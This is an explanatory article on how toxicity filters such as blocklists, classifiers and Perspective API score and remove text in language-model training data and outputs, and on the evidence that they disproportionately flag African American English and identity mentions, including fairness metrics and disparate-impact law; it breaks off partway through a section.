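# How toxicity filters treat minority dialects and identities in language-model training data and outputs

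## How toxicity filters score and remove text

A toxicity filter is a program that finds and removes abusive, hateful or sexual text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the web, and they can reproduce whatever that text contains, including slurs. Developers therefore filter the text before training, and many also filter what the finished model writes. The filters make mistakes, and researchers have found that they often remove text in African American English, and text that mentions gay people, Muslims or other minorities, at higher rates than other text.

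The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that runs a free scoring service called Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition depends on how a comment affects its readers. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted it in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a study from Google's sister company DeepMind, but cautioned that judgements under it vary with the raters' cultural background and the context they infer.

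### One sentence, three filters

Take the sentence "I am a gay man", on a personal web page that a developer has collected for training.

The crudest filter is a blocklist, which removes a whole document, harmless sentences included, if it contains any listed word. The best known is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was used to clean C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, about 365 million English web documents). Because a blocklist only matches strings of letters, it removes a page whether the writer used a listed word as an insult or was quoting an insult someone threw at them. It also doesn't catch cruel remarks written in ordinary vocabulary.

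A toxicity classifier is a statistical model that scores how likely people are to judge a passage toxic. Combinations of words affect the score, so "I am a gay man" and a threat against gay men can score differently, though not always by enough. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests purely because it named an identity. Perspective's score also does not depend on who is writing, to whom, or what came before in the conversation.

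A quality filter selects pages by their resemblance to reference text, not by toxicity. The developer chooses the reference text, trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and discards pages that resemble it too little. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages called WebText as the reference. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia articles cite. A personal page written in the first person has little in common with an encyclopedia, and the filter could discard it for that reason alone.

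In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) explain that blocklists and toxicity classifiers define what to remove and keep everything else, whereas quality filters define what to keep and remove everything else. Unusual writing therefore passes a toxicity filter by default but fails a quality filter. Low quality is also a poor proxy for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues scored two large corpora, C4 and the Pile, the highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than the mildly toxic ones. Quality filters are also more common. All 17 well-known models they list had some kind of quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter.

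### How a classifier gets its scores

Building a toxicity classifier starts with people rating comments. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed Jigsaw's procedure from interviews and published documents. Jigsaw gathered online comments, some of them from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. At least ten crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. The workers' instructions were looser than the public definition of toxicity, because a comment also counted if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, a worker could therefore mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone. Jigsaw then combined the ratings into a single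 label per comment.

Next comes training. Welbl and colleagues built a classifier of their own in which the mechanics are easy to follow. The label for each comment was the fraction of raters who called it toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten raters objected to would carry the label 0.7. The training program compares the model's score *p* with the label *y*, computes a penalty, and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. The penalty is called cross-entropy:

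−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

It is smallest when *p* equals *y*. After training on many thousands of rated comments, the model can score a comment nobody has rated, and its score estimates the share of raters who would have objected.

Jigsaw replaced the model inside Perspective several times. The early experiments considered only which words occurred, not their order. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that processes text byte by byte, which helps with deliberate misspellings and emoji. It was trained on 38 million human-labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a developer who sent in a long web page without splitting it would have judged the page by its opening paragraph.

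### What a score of 0.7 means

Welbl and colleagues explain that a toxicity score measures how certain the classifier is that text is toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not indicate more severe toxicity than a score of 0.5. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, says that a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. A common, widely recognised insult can therefore score higher than a vicious remark in coded language. Jigsaw trained a separate model to score severity.

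Perspective's score is designed as the probability that a text is toxic, but that probability does not hold for every corpus or every group of readers. Researchers disagree about whether the scores are calibrated. Welbl and colleagues say they are, meaning that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised them on a test set that was half toxic and half harmless. On such a set, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the text is toxic. If only one text in a hundred were toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise scored as before, the odds would fall to 7/3 × 1/99, a probability of about 2%. People's judgements also fall short of the scores. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of the participants agreed about content that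 Perspective had rated 90% likely to be toxic.

Developers choose a threshold and remove text that scores above it. Longpre and colleagues note that Jigsaw's documentation recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Some researchers have used much lower ones. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which removed 15%, 43% and 78% of it. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or above, so most of the removed text had been rated as probably harmless.

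### Where developers use the scores

The earliest use of toxicity filters is on the training data. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order as a quality filter, then the removal of duplicates, then the toxicity filter. The model never learns from the text these steps discard.

Developers can also steer a model while it is writing. PPLM, a method that Welbl and colleagues tested, uses a small classifier to estimate toxicity from the model's internal numerical state. At each step, PPLM shifts that state towards lower predicted toxicity, with a penalty for straying far from what the model would otherwise have written.

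Blocking outputs is simpler. Welbl and colleagues had the model write up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01 on their own toxicity classifier. If none did, they used the lowest-scoring one. Commercial services also block outputs. In its 2023 documentation, Google said that the safety ratings in its generative AI service give the probability that content is unsafe, not the severity of the harm.

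The last use is grading models. Researchers give a model the openings of sentences and score its continuations with Perspective. The standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, has 100,000 openings, and researchers collect 25 continuations for each. One of its two measures is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5. For Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model, that chance was 0.87 on toxic openings. The strictest training filter lowered it to 0.41, the output filter alone to 0.31, and the two together to 0.08. Filters work very well by this measure, which largely explains why developers use them.

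### Who used Perspective, and its closure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and almost two billion uses a day.

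The best-documented use of toxicity filters by language-model developers is to evaluate models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it this way. The article's introduction adds that these companies used the tool to reduce harmful training data, but in the interview Vasserman describes that only as something a developer might do.

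There is less public evidence that developers filter training data with Perspective than the literature sometimes suggests. Hartmann and colleagues write that Google and DeepMind report doing so, and that the Canadian developer Cohere reports a related pipeline. But for Google and DeepMind they cite Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues, whose papers describe experiments on small research models, not released products. For released models the evidence is second-hand. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) says that the technical report for Google's PaLM 2 mentions using Perspective scores in training, which does not necessarily mean that any text was removed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, says that Google's Gemini and DeepMind's Gopher used Perspective in training, but its table lists Gopher under quality filters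 and Gemini under in-house safety policy. Google and DeepMind have certainly tried filtering with Perspective, but it is not publicly known how many commercial models were trained on data filtered this way.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and the shift of Jigsaw's mission to other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Much of the research on biased filtering measured toxicity with Perspective, so after that date nobody will be able to rerun those measurements on new text.

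### Loss, perplexity and coverage

Researchers studying how filtering affects a model need to measure how well it handles a given kind of text, and the standard measure is loss. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Higher values of either mean that the model predicts the text less well.

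The unfiltered model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 per token on held-out C4 text. Its perplexity was therefore e^2.40, or about 11, which means its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. If a second model, trained on filtered data, had a loss of 2.60 on the same text (an invented figure), its perplexity would be about 13.5, or 22% higher.

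Coverage is how well a model can process and produce text about a group (topic coverage) or in a group's dialect (dialect coverage). Researchers usually estimate it by comparing a model's loss on such text with and without filtering. The comparison has to use the same text both times, because some text is harder for any model to predict. It is also only a partial test. Welbl and colleagues warn that a model can do well on such measures and still make bias worse.

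### African American English and White-aligned English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans use. Some sources call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It has its own rules, two of which come up often in work on filters. The first is habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, so "he be working" means that he usually works, or works a lot. The second is the dropped copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he working", which means that he is working now. The two forms differ in meaning, just as "he works" and "he is working" do in other varieties. AAE speakers can drop the verb roughly where other speakers could shorten "he is" to "he's", so they don't say "I don't know where he" for "I don't know where he is".

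Studies generally compare AAE with what they call White-aligned English (WAE) or, in some papers, White Mainstream English. Both terms refer to a comparison group, not to correct English.

A blocklist contains only words and phrases, so dialect grammar such as "he be working" cannot trigger it. A toxicity classifier takes the full text as input, so this grammar can affect the score if similar wording was often labeled toxic in the training comments. A quality filter compares a page with books and encyclopedia articles, where such a sentence rarely appears outside quotation marks.

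## What counts as disparate impact in a filter

A filter can remove one group's text more often than another's without anyone intending it. This kind of effect is called disparate impact, a term from American employment law.

### The legal doctrine

The disparate impact doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina power stations only in the Labor Department, where the best jobs paid less than the worst jobs in the other departments. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. Workers without a diploma could later qualify by passing two general aptitude tests. The requirements were the same for everybody, but 34% of white men in the state had finished high school and only 12% of Black men had. In another case, 58% of white candidates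 and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show a business necessity, and good intentions are no defence. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and white employees without diplomas were doing the same jobs well. But the Court also said that Title VII does not require employers to prefer less qualified applicants. When groups pass a test at different rates, the question is therefore whether the test measures something the job needs.

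A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment must prove that the discrimination was intentional, but a plaintiff who alleges disparate impact does not have to prove intent. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, describes the procedure for disparate impact claims that Congress wrote into law in 1991. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without that effect.

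As a rule of thumb for the first step, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The diploma requirement would fail this test, since 12% is about a third of 34%. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people.

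An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact doctrine, and in October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw much of its guidance. But liability under Title VII itself remains, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

Disparate impact is a term from employment law, so it applies only by analogy to removing web pages from a training corpus. Parts of the concept still fit well. A filter applies one rule to every document, but the results can differ by group. It then makes sense to ask whether the extra removals serve the filter's purpose and whether another filter could serve that purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

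Other parts of disparate impact apply poorly to filters. Documents don't have a race as job applicants do, so researchers have to sort them by dialect or by topic, which are different groupings. A page that mentions gay men may come from a gay man, a journalist or someone who hates gay men. The author of a deleted page also loses nothing comparable to a job and will probably never find out about the deletion. Any harm comes later, through the model.

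### Four different gaps

Studies of filters use words such as "bias" and "disproportionate" for at least four quantities. In the table, A and B are groups of documents, *s* is a document's toxicity score, *t* is the threshold, and P means "the share of".

| Gap between A and B | Formula | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | mean *s* in A − mean *s* in B | Scores |
| Removal rate | P(*s* > *t*, among A) − P(*s* > *t*, among B) | The filter's decisions |
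| False positive rate | P(*s* > *t*, among harmless A) − P(*s* > *t*, among harmless B) | The decisions, and a judgement of which documents are harmless |
| Share of the data | A's share after filtering − A's share before | The decisions, and the size of each group |

Two groups can have different average scores and still have the same share of their documents removed. If group A's documents all score 0.2 and group B's all score 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 removes nothing from either group. Removal rates can also differ when the averages are equal. If half of A's documents score 0.1 and half score 0.5, while all of B's score 0.3, a threshold of 0.4 removes half of A's documents and none of B's.

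A blocklist has no scores, so the first gap does not exist for it, and its removal rate is the share of documents that contain a listed word. The rate can differ if removal is measured in tokens instead. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), C4's blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents were longer than average.

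The result also depends on whether a study compares the text that a filter removes or the text that it keeps. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which for a filter means the share of documents kept. If a filter removes 10% of A and 1% of B, A's removal rate is ten times B's. But the filter keeps 90% of A and 99% of B, a ratio of 0.91, which passes. No filter that removes less than 20% of every group can fail the rule, so it is a very lenient standard for the light filtering that many developers do.

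The change in a group's share follows from the removal rates. If *R*(A) is the removal rate for A and *R* is the rate for the whole corpus, then

A's share after = A's share before × (1 − *R*(A)) / (1 − *R*)

Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a corpus, and the filter removes 40% of it and 10% of everything else. The dialect's share falls to 0.67%, which is a drop of a third of a percentage point in absolute terms and about one third in relative terms. The relative change is more informative for small groups because the absolute change can look negligible even when a group loses much of its share.

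### Why removal rates are ambiguous

A filter's removal rate for a group combines correct removals and mistakes. Write *b* for the group's base rate, meaning the share of its documents that are toxic, and *c* for the share of those toxic documents that the filter catches. With *f* for the false positive rate,

*R* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

A high *R* can come from a high base rate of toxic text or a high false positive rate. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the toxic text in two groups, A and B, of 1,000 documents each. In the first case, A has twice as many toxic documents as B, and the filter wrongly removes 5% of the harmless documents in each group. In the second case, both groups have the same number of toxic documents, but the filter wrongly removes 15% of A's harmless documents and 5% of B's.

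| | Case 1, A | Case 1, B | Case 2, A | Case 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic documents removed | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless documents removed | 40 | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| Removal rate | 22% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

The two filters differ in how many harmless documents they remove from each group. In case 1, A loses slightly fewer than B, while in case 2 it loses three times as many. Neither the removal rates nor A's share of the data reveals this difference. A's share falls from 50% to 47.4% in case 1 and to 47.3% in case 2.

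Nobody has read and rated the hundreds of millions of documents in a web corpus, so researchers compute removal rates instead. When Dodge and colleagues report that C4's blocklist "disproportionately removes text from and about minority individuals", they are describing removal rates. To find out whether a corpus is closer to case 1 or case 2, someone has to judge at least a sample of the removed documents.

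### Comparing groups without a threshold

Removal rates and false positive rates also change with the threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, a paper from Jigsaw, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that don't require choosing a threshold. These measures build on AUC (area under the curve), a standard statistic that gives the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

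The usual AUC is calculated over all comments. The Jigsaw measures split the comments into a subgroup, such as those that mention gay people, and a "background" of all the others. "Positive" here means toxic.

- **Subgroup AUC** draws both comments from the subgroup. A low value means that the classifier is bad at separating abuse of gay people from harmless remarks about them.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) sets a toxic comment from the background against a harmless comment that mentions the group. A low value means that harmless mentions often outscore real abuse, which leads to false positives.
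- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) sets a harmless background comment against a toxic comment that mentions the group. A low value means that the classifier often misses abuse involving the group.

Borkan and colleagues tested the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model on 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Testing only sentences that contained the word would have missed this problem, because the model ranked nearly all the toxic ones above the harmless ones but scored all of them too high compared with other sentences. In a later version, the BPSN AUC for the word was 0.91.

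These measures don't depend on how many toxic documents a group has, because each comparison pairs one toxic text with one harmless text. They would therefore normally distinguish the two cases in the table, with A's BPSN AUC about the same as B's in case 1 and clearly lower in case 2.

A high AUC does not protect a group from a badly chosen threshold, though. To catch smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues added a measure that they call the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is

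1/2 − P(a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment)

A gap of zero means that neither group tends to score higher, and 0.5 means that the subgroup's comments always score higher. In the later version of Perspective, sentences with "black" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and a gap of 0.32. A harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 82% of the time, but never higher than the toxic sentences. A developer could therefore have chosen a threshold that kept the harmless sentences with "black" and removed the toxic ones. A very low threshold, such as the 0.05 that Welbl and colleagues tried, could still have removed many more of the harmless sentences with "black" than of those without it.

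Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used the more common method, a fixed threshold. They trained classifiers on comments from the discussion platform Civil Comments and reported false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity as for other comments. They reported the same disparity in false negative rates, meaning that the classifiers also missed a larger share of the toxic comments that mention an identity.

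The second half of that finding probably comes from using the wrong denominator. Their best model before any correction had a reported false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 8% on identity comments, but its overall AUC was only 0.76. A model with error rates that low should have an AUC well above 0.9. The numbers do fit if the 3% and 8% are shares of all identity comments. Since 14.9% of those comments were toxic, the model would then have missed about 54% of the toxic ones, compared with about 44% for other comments. That gap is much smaller than the reported one. The recalculated false positive rates still differ, at roughly 3.5% for identity comments and 1% for others, but the published figures are too heavily rounded to give a precise ratio.

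### What happens when base rates differ

Groups differ in how much of their text raters call toxic. Of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues had people rate, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality. The rate was also high, at 23%, for comments that mention heterosexuality, so the subject of sexual orientation seems to attract hostile comments.

When groups have different base rates of toxicity, an imperfect filter generally cannot meet two reasonable demands at once. It should make mistakes equally often for each group, and its scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in both A and B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved this for classifiers in papers about predicting human behaviour.

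Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no decisions, and case 1 already illustrates it. The error rates there are equal. But of the 220 documents that the filter removed from A, 180 were toxic, or 82%, while for B it was 90 of 135, or 67%. A removal was better evidence of toxicity in A than in B. If *v* is the share of removed documents that really are toxic, the quantities have to obey

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

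If two groups have the same *v* and the same *c* but different base rates *b*, then their false positive rates *f* must differ. (A filter that makes no false positives at all escapes, because *v* is then 1 and *f* is 0 for both groups.)

Kleinberg and his co-authors worked with the scores themselves. Call the average score of toxic documents *u* and the average score of harmless documents *h*, and suppose that both are the same for A and B. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of a whole group must equal its base rate, so for each group

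*b* = *b* × *u* + (1 − *b*) × *h*

Rearranged, this gives *h* / (1 − *u*) = *b* / (1 − *b*). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.25 for a group with a base rate of 20% and 0.11 for a group with 10%, so the equation cannot hold for both. The contradiction disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, giving every toxic document a 1 and every harmless document a 0.

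An invented example shows the consequence for a developer who uses a single threshold. A classifier gives every document a score of either 0.55 or 0.05 and is perfectly calibrated for both groups. A has 200 toxic documents in 1,000, and B has 100 in 1,000. Calibration requires that 300 of A's documents score 0.55, of which 165 are toxic and 135 harmless, and that 100 of B's do, of which 55 are toxic and 45 harmless. A threshold of 0.5 then wrongly removes 135 of A's 800 harmless documents, about 17%, and 45 of B's 900, which is 5%. The filter treats documents with the same chance of being toxic in the same way, yet it is more than three times as likely to remove a harmless document from A as one from B.

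A developer who wants equal false positive rates could set a higher threshold for group A. The developer would need to know which group each document belongs to, and would keep some documents from group A that are just as likely to be toxic as documents the filter removes from group B. In legal terms, this would reduce disparate impact through something that looks like disparate treatment.

A gap in false positives is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has learned something untrue about a group, but base rates don't explain every gap. In the template sentences that Borkan and colleagues used, half were toxic and half harmless across all the identity terms, so the early Perspective model's 0.43 for "homosexual" came from an error about the word, not from unequal amounts of toxic text in the test.

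### False positives depend on the judge

Calculating any quantity here except average scores, removal rates and shares of the data requires knowing which documents are toxic. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on reliable labels and that this "doesn't hold in all use cases". Their template sentences avoid the problem because they are so simple that few people would dispute their labels, but real comments are harder to label.

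Reichert and colleagues labeled a comment toxic if at least 50% of its raters found it toxic. If a filter removed a comment that 40% of raters found toxic, they counted the removal as a false positive. With a threshold of 30%, the same removal would have counted as correct. For a second test, they used 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity. They assumed that none of the tweets was toxic, so they counted every tweet a classifier flagged as a mistake. Many American voters would disagree with that assumption for at least some members, and some of the flags may have been correct.

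Raters can also disagree along group lines, for instance when those who don't speak a dialect take offence at phrases that its speakers find ordinary. In case 1, the filter had a false positive rate of 5% for both groups. If a second panel read A's 200 toxic documents and found half of them harmless, the filter would still remove the same 220 documents. But if it had caught both halves equally well, 90 of the 180 removals that had counted as correct would now count as mistakes. A's false positive rate would rise from 5% (40 out of 800) to 14% (130 out of 900), while B's would stay at 5%. Changing only the raters would therefore produce almost exactly case 2.

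## Why African American English is scored as toxic

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used this pair, from the linguist Arthur Spears, to illustrate why classifiers penalise the dialect. According to them, the people who label training comments often don't know AAE and take offence at phrases that its speakers find harmless. These annotators therefore label AAE text offensive more often, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to treat the dialect's words as evidence of toxicity.

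Many labellers are unlikely to know AAE. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that 48% of the workers who labelled one widely used dataset of abusive tweets were in Venezuela.

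How a classifier learns the dialect's words is easiest to see in a simple model that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to get a score. With *y* again as the label (here 1 for offensive, 0 for not) and *p* as the score, training adjusts the weights until, for each word,

sum of (*y* − *p*) over all training texts that contain the word = 0

In practice developers also penalise large weights, so the sum is only close to zero. The average score of the texts containing a word is therefore close to their average label. Suppose 100 training tweets contain "finna", an AAE word for "about to", and annotators labelled 40 of them offensive. The scores of those 100 tweets will then average about 0.4. If the 40 tweets also contain insults, training can assign positive weight to the insults and leave the weight of "finna" near zero. But if the annotators were reacting to the dialect, the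 40 tweets have little in common except AAE words. Training then assigns positive weight to those words, which raises the score of every harmless tweet in which they later appear.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect annotations, a model may learn and amplify a spurious correlation between AAE and abuse, for instance because of how researchers collected the training tweets. A gap in scores therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were biased.

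### How researchers identify AAE in tweets

Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, so most of these studies use a dialect classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million US users sent in 2013. They looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 people) where each tweet was sent, then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets.

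The model gives each of the four groups its own vocabulary, meaning a probability for every word, and treats each tweet as a mixture of the four. It starts with guesses about which vocabulary each word came from and revises them one word at a time. Leaving out some smoothing, the probability that a word came from group *k* is proportional to

(the word's frequency in *k*'s vocabulary) × (*m* + 10 × *c*) / (*n* + 10)

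where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *m* is how many of those the model currently assigns to group *k*, and *c* is group *k*'s share of the population where the author tweets. After 300 rounds, words such as "talmbout" (talking about) have settled in the African American vocabulary. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that the model assigns there.

Blodgett and colleagues chose the 10 in this formula. It gives an author's neighbourhood as much influence as ten words, and the average tweet had only about nine. A tweet made up of words that everybody uses equally will therefore get an AAE score of about 0.9 if its author tweets from neighbourhoods that are 90% Black. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) acknowledges that a tweet in the released corpus can get a high score from either its location or its words. When researchers apply the model to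 text without a location, only the words count.

The method does find AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as typical of the African American vocabulary as of the others. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent among users with high AAE scores as among white-aligned users.

But the classifier cannot establish an author's race. Many African Americans don't use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some people who aren't African American do use it. Sap and colleagues compared the AAE scores with the race Twitter users reported in a survey and found a weak correlation (0.21). The classifier also counts single words and ignores their order, so it can miss a tweet that combines AAE grammar with ordinary vocabulary. It was built for tweets, so it may work less well on web pages.

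### The gap in trained classifiers

Sap and colleagues mainly studied two datasets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 tweets from 2017 and one of about 100,000 from 2018. The AAE score correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 dataset and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the 2018 dataset. Its correlation with hate speech, a more serious label, was 0.14 in the 2018 dataset and slightly negative in the 2017 one. The association was therefore strongest for the milder labels, which cover rudeness and swearing.

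Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from training. Of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in WAE. The corresponding rates for the "abusive" label in the 2018 dataset were 26% and 4.5%. Sap and colleagues treat these gaps as a sign of discriminatory impact. But some gap would be expected even from a calibrated classifier, because the annotators had applied these labels to a larger share of the AAE tweets.

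The difference also appeared in tweets not selected for abuse. The 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for WAE tweets. For tweets by users who had reported their own race, which can be compared without the dialect classifier, the averages were 20% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Interpreting either result as bias requires assuming that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues state that they made this assumption without testing it.

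Perspective's scores also rose with the AAE score, but the strength of the correlation varied between datasets. It was 0.45 in the 2018 dataset and only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. Ordinary AAE tweets were evidently much less likely to get high toxicity scores from Perspective than those in a dataset collected to study abuse. The weak correlation doesn't mean the effect was negligible, because there can still be a large gap at a particular threshold.

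Davidson and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the dataset. They trained the same type of word-based classifier on five datasets, then ran each classifier on tweets by users whose language the dialect classifier rated, on average, as at least 80% African American or at least 80% white. The table shows the most common negative label for each dataset.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Tweets | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
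|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (2016) | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (2016) | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowd workers (2017) | 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers (2017) | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers (2018) | 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism was the only label given significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and only by the classifier trained on the first dataset, which applied it to less than 1% of either group. The crowd-labelled datasets produced the largest gaps, which is consistent with untrained annotators misreading the dialect. But the classifier trained on the activists' labels still labelled Black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. Either the activists shared some of the crowd workers' bias, or part of the gap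 has another cause.

### Whether annotators misjudge the dialect

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk to test whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they knew it was AAE. Five workers rated each of 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets under each of three conditions. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its likely dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with a note giving the author's likely race. Everyone said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

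In the control group, workers answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they saw a note on the tweet's dialect and 30.1% when they saw one on the author's likely race. The share who said they were offended themselves fell from 26.9% in the control group to 18.0% with the race note. It was 23.2% with the dialect note, but the change in the average rating was not statistically significant.

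The experiment changed more than what workers knew about AAE, although its results are often cited as evidence that ignorance of the dialect causes the bias. The instructions for both notes also said that the n-word spelled with a final "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. The race version gave examples of tweets by Black users with the answer "not toxic" already filled in, one of them using "ass" and another the n-word. It also warned workers that they might get less work if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Some workers may have followed these hints, and Sap and colleagues mention that people may change their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that instructions can considerably reduce how often annotators label AAE offensive, but it doesn't show how much of the original labelling came from unfamiliarity with the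 dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) adds that such prompts can strengthen annotators' biases instead.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answer questionnaires about their own views. Five posts were in AAE, five contained swear words and five were hostile to Black people, with no overlap. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs through denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

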